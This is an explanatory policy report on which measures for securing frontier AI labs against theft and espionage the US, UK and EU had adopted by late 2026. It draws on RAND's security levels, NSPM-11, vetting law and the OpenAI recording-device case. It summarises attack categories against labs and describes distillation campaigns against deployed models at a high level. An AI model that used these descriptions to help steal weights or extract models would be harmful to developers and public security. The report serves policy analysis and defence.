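# Which Recommendations for Securing AI Labs Governments Had Adopted by the End of 2026

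## What the proposals asked for and how adoption is graded

AI lab security means protecting the companies that train the most capable AI models from theft, espionage and sabotage. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers or simply labs. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, government advisers and two of the labs published proposals for protecting labs from foreign states, and most of the authors wanted governments to help. Some asked for intelligence briefings or background checks on staff, some for guarded data centres, and one group wanted a licensing agency. Judging how much of this the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had put in place by 4 December 2026 requires some definitions.

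### Why a state would steal a model

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its job well, and they end up holding what the model has learned. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the file is worth stealing because it costs a great deal to produce and very little to use. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a model at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the file, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The thief can then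 run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China give its government a further motive to steal models. Anthropic (2025) argued in a submission to the White House that the theft of even one frontier model could seriously damage the whole system of export controls, because the thief gets the result of the computing without needing the hardware. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner was most worried about the theft of a model able to do AI research by itself. He argued that China could put it to work at once and any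 American lead would disappear.

Aschenbrenner also thought that protecting weights was less urgent than protecting the labs' research methods, which he calls algorithmic secrets. In his view, stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much, but the methods were already valuable and almost unprotected. Weights can take up terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them out, whereas an engineer can simply remember a method. RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect, and it says that its study excludes architecture, training data and source code. A secure data centre might therefore guard the weights well but do little to protect the methods, which depends more on the choice of staff.

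Theft also differs from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A distiller sends a deployed model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to imitate them, without ever copying the file of weights. NSPM-11, the US national security memorandum on AI of 5 June 2026, specifically mentions distillation attacks, and HiddenLayer, a security vendor, describes them in a comment on the memorandum as taking value through interaction. The distiller gets some of the model's abilities, still has to pay for a training run, and may look like any other customer. Fences and locked server rooms don't prevent this, but limiting how many queries one account can make helps somewhat, and RAND recommends it. RAND counts distillation among its attacks because its study covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft, but it makes sense to keep the two apart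 when judging governments, because a measure against distillation can leave the weights just as easy to steal.

### RAND's attacks and security levels

The RAND team, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies. With their help, it listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights ("attack vectors") in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking through unpatched software, stolen passwords or badly configured systems. But twelve involve physical intrusion or human spies, from bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate to an armed break-in. RAND also warns that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, so a lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

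The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for attackers of different strengths against an average technology company with ordinary defences. They rated eight attacks as likely infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for leading state-backed groups or the most capable states. A company worried only about criminals can ignore those eight, and many companies may never have considered them.

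From the attackers RAND derived five security levels. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Examples of what RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, compulsory outside security reviews |
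| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, the lab's own insiders | A programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

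SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much effort the attacker makes. SL4 covers the kind of operation that a top intelligence agency can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 covers the handful of operations it cares about most, so the same country can be the attacker at both levels.

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. That judgement is a large part of the case for involving governments. The labs still have a responsibility to act on their own, and RAND's summary lists priorities it calls urgent for them, most of them feasible within about a year.

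The levels are less precise than the table suggests. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. RAND adds that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a legislature that simply wrote "SL3" into a statute would be using the lists for a purpose RAND did not design them for.

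### The proposals

RAND published an interim version of its study in 2023 and the final version in 2024. The study mainly recommends that labs plan for a full range of attackers and raise their security accordingly. It does not cover government action, so it fits this list poorly, but later authors borrowed its security levels, which are the closest thing the field has to a common measure.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan from the small company Gladstone AI dated 26 February 2024, made the most far-reaching demands. It called for the executive branch to impose interim safeguards on labs, and for Congress then to create a licensing agency backed by civil and criminal liability. The State Department commissioned the plan under a contract that TIME put at $250,000, though the opening page states that the views are the authors' own. The plan addresses the risk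 that labs lose control of their own systems as well as the risk of theft. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On the Gladstone Report*, the full plan includes cybersecurity requirements for labs and argues that these would help American competitiveness, because stolen weights help competitors.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024, argued that labs could be made safe against a determined state only with government help. It proposed data centres cut off from outside networks, security clearances for researchers and constant testing by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Its urgency depends on a forecast that AI will match or exceed people across most knowledge work by about 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If the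 forecast is wrong, there is more time to secure the labs, but they would be just as easy to steal from in the meantime.

In early 2025 the White House invited the public to suggest policies for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic replied on 6 March. On lab security, it mainly asked for a partnership in which intelligence agencies share threat information with labs and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for the computing clusters used to train and run models. OpenAI replied on 13 March in a submission signed by its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025). He proposed a voluntary partnership, overseen by the Commerce Department, that would give companies classified threat intelligence and protect participants from certain state laws.

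Nevo returned to the subject in 2025 with *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The paper called for a national effort over two to three years, led from the White House, to develop what SL5 requires. It puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars. Nevo bases the case for public money on two market failures. A lab bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. (Aschenbrenner makes much the same argument about security measures that slow research by ten per cent.) Nevo asks for "optionality", meaning that the tools should exist in case the country needs them, whether or not labs use them all straight away. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of around 40 people, has adopted the same aim. One of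 its leaders said in a talk titled *Security* that it wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years.

All six documents were published in the United States, and those that address a government address the American one. Applying their requests to the UK and EU is still a fair way to compare protection, but it is a less fair test of whether the UK and EU responded to advice, since none of the documents were addressed to them.

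### Five kinds of request

The requests overlap a good deal once the agency names are gone, and they fall into five kinds.

| Kind | What the government would do | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Tell labs who is targeting them and how | Anthropic, Lehane, Nevo |
| Vetting | Help check staff for foreign ties, coercion or other risks | *Situational Awareness*, Nevo |
| Secure sites | Build or approve data centres that can resist state attackers | *Situational Awareness*, Nevo |
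| Standards and technical help | Write security standards, test defences, fund research | Harris and colleagues, Anthropic, Lehane, *Situational Awareness*, Nevo |
| Legal duties | Oblige labs by law to protect their weights, or to disclose how they do so | Harris and colleagues |

Some requests are hard to classify. Anthropic asked for faster security clearances, which involve background checks, but this report groups that request with briefings because its purpose was to let industry staff work with the agencies. Vetting covers checks that decide who may access the weights. Lehane mentioned controls on personnel and weights as possible conditions for data centres in allied countries, but he did not ask for a programme to vet staff at home.

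The bottom row has the least support, since only Gladstone asked outright for binding rules on labs. Anthropic suggested that security requirements for systems sold to the federal government could serve as an incentive. Nevo left open whether adoption should be compulsory, rewarded or voluntary. Lehane, writing for OpenAI, proposed exempting companies in his partnership from state rules on the security of frontier models. A government that sets up briefings is doing what both labs requested, while one that legislates on security is going further than either lab did.

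### How the grades work

Six grades describe how far a government had gone with each kind of measure by 4 December 2026:

- **Binding:** the measure is in force and someone can enforce it against a developer.
- **Voluntary:** the measure is operating, and developers are free to join or stay out.
- **Ordered:** a government has directed an agency to act, but there is no public sign that the work is running.
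- **Proposed:** the measure exists only as a bill, a draft or a recommendation.
- **Withdrawn:** a government adopted or proposed the measure and then dropped it.
- **None:** there is no public trace of a measure of this kind.

These grades measure whether a recommendation has legal force and is carried out in practice, not how secure a lab ends up. The difference matters most for laws. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to publish a yearly account of how it secures its weights, and a regulator can fine a company that publishes nothing or something false. Company A reports that its weights sit on an isolated network behind four independent layers of defence. Company B reports that two thousand employees can copy its weights to a laptop. Both accounts are true, so both companies have complied, and the regulator cannot make Company B restrict that access.

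This invented act imposes a disclosure duty, which legally requires developers to state how they secure their weights but sets no standard for that security. The duty is binding because a developer that ignores it pays a fine. But the same country scores "none" on protection duties, which require developers to secure their weights to some standard. Recording only "binding" would make the country look much safer than it is.

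Company B might improve its security before its first report is due if it expects customers or investors to read the report. It might also write a vaguer report. Some vagueness is legitimate, since RAND accepts that labs hold security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders, and a very exact report would help a thief. For the act to become a protection duty, the legislature would have to require a result, such as the ability to withstand the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. It would also be wise to give someone the power to inspect.

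A high grade does not show that a proposal caused the measure. The White House request of 2025 drew 10,068 responses, according to NITRD, the federal office that published them, and several authors had asked for the same things. When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* stated that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. LawAI, a legal research group, praised the plan's emphasis on lab security and cited Aschenbrenner for why it was needed. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner may each have had some influence, but the plan could have contained the same passage without them. Some of the proposals' advice may also have come from government, since RAND interviewed government security specialists and Gladstone consulted more than two hundred people, including officials from three governments.

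Secrecy is harder to correct for, because an intelligence agency may already be briefing labs or testing their defences without saying so, and outsiders can't grade classified work. A grade of "ordered" or "none" may therefore be too low. This error is more likely for some of the five kinds of request than for others. Statutes are public, so if nobody can find a legal duty, there very probably is none. Threat briefings are confidential by design, so the lack of any public trace is much weaker evidence that none took place.

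## Threat briefings and intelligence sharing

Anthropic, Lehane and Nevo wanted the US government to warn labs about the states targeting them. Lab staff need security clearances to attend classified briefings, and Anthropic had asked for faster clearances. For sharing to work, labs also need a way to report attacks to the government. An agency that hears about a break-in at one lab can warn the others, and it may recognise the attacker from earlier operations.

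### How a warning reaches a lab

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign intelligence service discusses bribing a technician who repairs servers for an American lab. Analysts first have to decide whether the messages are genuine and which lab they concern. They then have to word the warning carefully, because if it repeats what was in the messages and the foreign service learns of it, the service will realise that someone is intercepting its messages and change how it communicates.

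The NSA therefore has to choose how much to leave out of a warning. It could publish a notice that foreign spies are interested in people who work for AI companies, which reveals no secrets but barely helps the lab. It could give the technician's name to the lab's head of security, provided that person has a clearance and can get to a room approved for classified conversations. For hacking, the agency can take a useful middle course by declassifying a list of the internet addresses and malicious files that the attackers use. The lab can load the list into its monitoring software without learning where the agency got the information. A warning about a bribed technician can't be turned into a list like that, so the classified channel matters most for the attacks RAND lists that involve human spies.

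Security clearances slow intelligence sharing. An investigation can take months, and people who are not US citizens generally don't qualify. This is a problem for AI labs because the industry relies in large part on scientists and engineers who moved to the United States, as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) acknowledged. Even a cleared head of security may learn that a technician is a risk and be unable to tell colleagues why he has to leave. Rooms approved for classified material are expensive, and a lab without one has to send someone to a government building, even during an attack.

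Reports from labs to the government pose a different problem, because a lab that admits to a break-in creates a record that a regulator, a customer or a shareholder's lawyer may later ask to see. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a legal briefing on another voluntary scheme, lists liability and confidentiality among the issues companies have to consider before joining.

A reporting channel does exist. In January 2025, two months before Anthropic and OpenAI sent their submissions to the White House, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook on how AI developers and their customers can voluntarily share information about incidents. CISA is the civilian agency that defends most federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. According to Horizon's mid-2026 survey, *Who's doing what on AI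 security in the US government?*, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, so a lab might reasonably wonder how quickly the agency would follow up on a report.

### NSM-25 and its replacement

President Biden signed the 2024 memorandum, known as NSM-25, on 24 October of that year. It set a policy of protecting American AI companies from foreign intelligence services and, where necessary, giving them "appropriate Government assistance". Two tasks with deadlines followed:

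- Within 90 days, the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to review the country's intelligence priorities, which guide what the agencies collect. They were to recommend changes that would help the agencies spot foreign threats to American AI.
- Within 180 days, the Director's office had to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to reduce those risks on a continuing basis.

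Both tasks concerned which threats to look for, which an agency has to settle before it can warn a lab. Neither required anyone to brief a lab. The deadlines fell on 22 January and 22 April 2025, both after President Trump took office on 20 January. Intelligence priorities are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed any of them.

NSM-25 stayed formally in force until 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it. Like NSM-25, the new memorandum gives the Director of National Intelligence a collection task, but the priority is now foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. A new Chinese military model clearly fits that description, but a Chinese plan to recruit an engineer at an American lab fits it less well than it fitted NSM-25, which covered such plans exactly.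 The agencies may still be looking for them under their ordinary counterintelligence work, or under the classified annex that NSPM-11 called for within 90 days.

### The information-sharing centre

Companies in an industry use an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, to warn each other about attacks. Banks, water companies and hospitals have them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan as saying the centre would promote "the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S ..." The plan assigned the task to the Department of Homeland Security, working with CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) and the White House cyber director.

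Seven months later, the centre was still at the planning stage. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was moving through government and that he knew of no launch date. Officials were still weighing how much government and industry should each lead, and they did not want to duplicate what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Some labs might share the concern about duplication. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, wrote in *The AI Security Landscape* of building on existing information-sharing mechanisms. No public announcement of the centre's opening had appeared by 4 December 2026.

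Opening the centre would meet only part of what the labs asked for. A hospital facing phishing emails written by an AI model would benefit from it at least as much as the company that made the model. Labs could use the centre to compare notes and report attacks, but it would have too many members to be a good place to share secret information about a technician at one lab.

The government has moved faster on sharing information about software flaws. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models discover, and the White House launched it six weeks later as Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes AI companies, banks and utilities using it to avoid scanning for the same flaws twice and to decide which to fix first. Gold Eagle can help a lab indirectly by repairing software that the lab runs, but it was not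 set up to tell the lab which foreign intelligence service is trying to break in.

### Section 4(c) of NSPM-11

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 comes closest to what the proposals wanted. It orders the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with companies within 120 days, working through the NSA's AI Security Center. The purpose is to help secure the most advanced American AI, including from distillation attacks. The partnerships may include six forms of help:

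- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which teams attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone
- better physical and computer security for data centres
- technical support similar to what defence contractors receive

The list covers a large part of what Anthropic, Lehane, Aschenbrenner and Nevo had requested, but its legal force is weak. No lab has to join, because the partnerships are with "willing" companies, and agencies don't have to offer any particular one of the six forms of help, which partnerships "may include". If the NSA ran one joint exercise with one lab and shared no intelligence, it could still argue that it had developed the kind of partnership the section describes. A lab that wanted briefings and didn't get them could not sue, because the memorandum creates no rights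 enforceable against the government. The memorandum also makes all the work subject to available funding.

The last item on the list may be the most practical, because the NSA would be extending an existing service to new customers. Its AI Security Center is part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with defence contractors against state-backed hackers.

The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026. By 4 December, no public announcement had named a lab as a partner under section 4(c). In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. That programme comes from the June executive order and examines what models can do, so an agency could test a model thoroughly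 without discussing who was trying to steal it.

NSA has also almost certainly renamed the unit responsible for the partnerships, from the AI Security Center to the Super Intelligence Security Center, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes a centre in the same part of the agency. (An October press release, NSA (2026), uses a similar new name for NIST's AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) On the web page, NSA promises "Intel-Driven collaboration with industry" but names no lab. It says the centre's purpose is the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry, which is narrower than protecting the companies that train frontier models.

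The CIA has been in touch with some of the same firms. Its new Office of Corporate Partnerships had engaged with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX by September, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The office exists to support the CIA's missions, so those talks may have been about buying technology. ExecutiveBiz also describes an NSA reorganisation, including a new AI centre, that was due to begin in October 2026 and finish in January 2027. The deadline for the partnerships therefore fell during the reorganisation, which could explain some delay.

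On 4 October, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Jay Clayton leads it. As Director of National Intelligence, he is also one of the four officials whom section 4(c) made responsible for the partnerships. Days after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a company office, Clayton gave a television interview about foreign espionage. His warning that companies and the government both had to be wary of it, reported in *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026), was too general for a lab's security team to do much with.

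CISA has no seat on the Force, which coordinates the government's contact with labs, even though the agency publishes the reporting playbook and was helping to plan the information-sharing centre. Geller (2026) noted CISA's absence on 5 October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, and reported that it was still absent on 2 November in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*.

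### Why a lab might decline

Labs also have reason to be careful about telling the NSA about holes in their security, because the agency also evaluates their products. The June executive order told the NSA to maintain a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are at hacking, and the agency's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers may never learn their results. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, objected that a company can neither see the benchmark nor contest it.

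NSPM-11 orders national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as applying to AI companies that keep limiting how the government uses their technology. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing. A lab that receives threat intelligence under a government contract may therefore lose that intelligence if it has a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military uses its models, unless an agency asks for an exception. Informal briefings could continue, because the rule applies only to contracts.

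Anthropic has particular reason to consider this, since the administration imposed an export-control ban on the company in 2026 and later lifted it. None of this shows that Anthropic or any other lab has refused a partnership, but it does make the condition that labs be "willing" harder to meet than it looks.

### The distillation advisory

The best public example of the government telling labs who is targeting them concerns distillation, and the labs supplied some of the information first. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. According to Just Security, Anthropic revealed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign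 entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. His memo included a plan to share intelligence with US companies and develop best practices for countering the campaigns, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

The NSA, CISA and the FBI followed on 8 September with a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. CyberScoop quotes the agencies describing distillation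 as the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. A developer's security team can search its records for the same patterns and close the accounts responsible. The agencies also recommended countermeasures, but no lab has to adopt them.

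Intelligence agencies probably added less on distillation than they could on theft. A developer can see distillation happening because the questions arrive on its servers. It has more trouble identifying who is behind thousands of false accounts, or learning whether a rival has noticed the same thing, and the government can help with both. When a foreign intelligence service bribes a technician to steal from a lab, the lab may see nothing unusual, while an agency listening to that service knows the plan in advance.

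AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* explains that the advisory concerns the outputs of American models, not stolen weights. The advisory is public, so the six companies can also read how, according to the agencies, they disguised their requests, and can change their methods.

The American measures earn quite different grades:

| Measure | Who tells whom | Grade |
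|---|---|---|
| NSM-25's intelligence tasks | Agencies look for threats to AI companies, with no order to pass them on | Withdrawn |
| CISA's reporting playbook | Labs tell the government | Voluntary |
| Information-sharing centre for AI | Companies and the government tell one another | Proposed |
| Partnerships under section 4(c) | Agencies tell willing labs | Ordered |
| Distillation advisory | Agencies tell everyone | Voluntary |

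The United States gets a rating of "ordered" for threat briefings as a whole because the proposals were mainly about theft by foreign states, and section 4(c) is the only current measure in the table designed to give individual labs intelligence about such theft. A rating of "voluntary" would be defensible if distillation counted as theft. It may also be accurate for section 4(c) if confidential briefings have already begun.

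### The United Kingdom

Britain has two agencies suited to briefing AI labs on threats. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, handles computer security. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, handles spies, insiders and physical intrusion. Because both advise businesses from inside an intelligence service, they can pass on a warning with fewer handoffs than if the NSA had to go through a civilian body such as CISA. Google DeepMind, one of the main frontier labs, has its headquarters in London.

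Most of what the two agencies publish is general guidance. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA led a group of national agencies in writing guidelines for secure AI development, addressed to anyone who builds AI systems. On 22 June 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, signed a joint statement with his counterparts in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (Crowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) urges leaders of organisations of every kind, including many that will never train a model, to act on the way AI is changing cyber risk.

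The NCSC also runs Early Warning, a free service that alerts British organisations to signs of an attack on their networks. AI labs can sign up like any other organisation. The service does share real threat information, and it would help against some ordinary hackers. But because it works by matching known signs of trouble to an organisation's internet addresses, it wouldn't tell DeepMind that a foreign intelligence service had taken an interest in one of its engineers.

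No public source shows either agency running a programme of threat briefings for frontier labs, so the UK's grade is "none". Secrecy makes this one of the least certain grades. The UK also has few frontier developers, and the two agencies already talk to businesses, so they might not need a named programme to reach those developers.

### The European Union

The EU is in a weaker position because its treaties leave national security to the member states and it has no intelligence service comparable to the NSA or GCHQ. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes regular threat reports and supports national authorities, but it depends on governments choosing to share secret intelligence. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models, is a regulator rather than an intelligence agency.

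The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, whereas reporting in the US is voluntary. But the proposals mainly asked governments to share information with labs, and neither ENISA nor the AI Office has a public programme for briefing labs about the states that target them, so the EU's grade for briefings is also "none".

A European lab might still get warnings from its own government. French agencies could brief Mistral, for example, but that would be a French measure and would not appear in EU records. The EU grade is more reliable than the British one because ENISA and the AI Office have much less secret intelligence to share.

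## Vetting of lab staff and insider threats

Bribing a technician works because the lab already trusts the technician. Labs need to vet staff before trusting them and to monitor them afterwards through an insider-threat programme, for instance by recording who copies large files. Vetting alone is not enough because a loyal engineer can run into debt, or receive a threat against a parent abroad, years after passing every check.

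Aschenbrenner wanted security clearances for researchers. Nevo's proposal was more modest but more detailed. He wanted CISA to work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that runs most federal background investigations, to develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. The process had to keep hiring reasonably quick, and he accepted that it might need exceptions to employment law. He also wanted CISA and CAISI to help labs restrict access to model weights, and employees to have a clear way to contact the government when someone threatens them.

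### Who decides, and on what records

Background checks in the United States differ in who makes the decision, what they can look at, and what a rejected person can do about it.

| Form | Who decides | Records | What a rejected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's check | The lab | Court and credit records, references, degrees, public web pages | Correct errors in a purchased report, or sue over discrimination |
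| Government-assisted vetting | Usually the employer, with information from an agency | The same, plus whatever the agency agrees to search | Depends on the scheme; nuclear plant workers can ask for an internal review |
| Security clearance | A federal agency | A long questionnaire, interviews, government and intelligence files | See the reasons, as far as secrecy permits, and appeal within the government |

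Employers' background checks can catch an invented degree or a criminal conviction, but they are unlikely to catch an agent of a foreign intelligence service that has had time to prepare, because the service will choose someone with a real degree and no criminal record.

A clearance investigation goes much further. Applicants list their relatives and close contacts abroad, and investigators interview people who know them. Courts almost never overrule the result, since the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance. But a clearance only gives access to classified information, and a lab's weights are ordinarily a company's private property. An engineer also needs an agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor the application, for a job that requires a clearance. To clear every researcher who can reach the weights, the government would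 have to classify the work or set up a new programme for unclassified secrets.

Nuclear power stations already use government-assisted vetting, and Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Federal rules require a plant's operator to vet anyone allowed into sensitive areas without an escort. The operator checks identity, work history and credit, arranges a psychological assessment, and sends fingerprints through the Commission to the FBI, which returns any criminal record. The operator then decides whether to grant access. Labs could copy most of this, but fingerprint checks mainly identify people with criminal records. A lab worried about foreign states would also want the government to search counterintelligence files.

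Those files are hard to use. Suppose an agency tells a lab that an applicant has a worrying connection but won't say what it is. The applicant can't rebut a claim she has never seen. If she sues for discrimination, the lab will struggle to defend itself because its real reason is secret. The agency could give only warnings it is willing to explain in court, but then the lab would hear about very few spies.

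### Employment law and foreign staff

US law lets a lab investigate its staff quite thoroughly if it treats them alike. The lab can ask everyone who applies to the team that handles model weights whether they have outside employers or receive money from foreign governments, and it can monitor what people do on company computers. It needs an applicant's written consent before buying a background report, and it must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of the report. It generally can't require a lie-detector test, although intelligence agencies use them on their own staff.

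In the United States, singling people out by origin is mostly illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin, so a lab can't reserve extra checks for engineers born in China. The Immigration and Nationality Act also stops most employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, though people on temporary work visas aren't protected in this way.

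Title VII lets an employer turn away someone who fails a national security requirement that a statute or executive order attaches to the job. The immigration law permits a citizens-only rule where a law or a government contract requires one. A lab that adopts the same rule on its own can't use either exception. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying. The company had claimed that export-control law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in 2025, but a lab's lawyers would still take it into account. Labs can't exempt themselves from these laws, which is probably the best argument for government involvement in vetting.

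Vetting would burden labs largely because so many of their staff come from abroad. A rule modelled on security clearances would exclude nearly all the non-citizens. Under a softer rule, most of the people flagged would be innocent, because spies are rare. For example, if 2,000 people at a lab can reach the weights and two of them work for a foreign intelligence service, a check that catches half the spies and wrongly flags five per cent of everyone else will flag one spy and about a hundred innocent people. If the check relies on relatives abroad, nearly all of the hundred will be immigrants. The lab could then remove a twentieth of the team or investigate each person flagged, which would take time and lose some goodwill.

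Excluding people can also make a lab less secure. An engineer whose parents live under an authoritarian government is easier to extort. The lab needs him to report a threat immediately, but he is less likely to do so if he expects to lose his job. Nevo's proposed channel to the government would cost little and would be most useful to these employees.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint alleges that he planned to place more devices around the office and had asked about meeting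 rooms and calendars. The conference room had no camera when the device was planted, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September.

Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that the complaint does not allege spying.

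Prosecutors came closer to alleging it when they argued against bail in a filing on 18 October. They described frequent contact between Alfozan and an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also said he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. They suggested that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. His lawyers replied that he was working towards US citizenship and had a naturalisation interview on 6 November. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October.

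A month later, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Judge Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and on 24 November ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

The allegations are still serious. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for legitimate reasons, so this does not prove theft. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's coverage, quotes prosecutors complaining that the defence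 "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete." The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

Prosecutors proved a link to a state in an earlier case, when a jury in 2022 convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had passed on information that could identify and locate Twitter users, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*.

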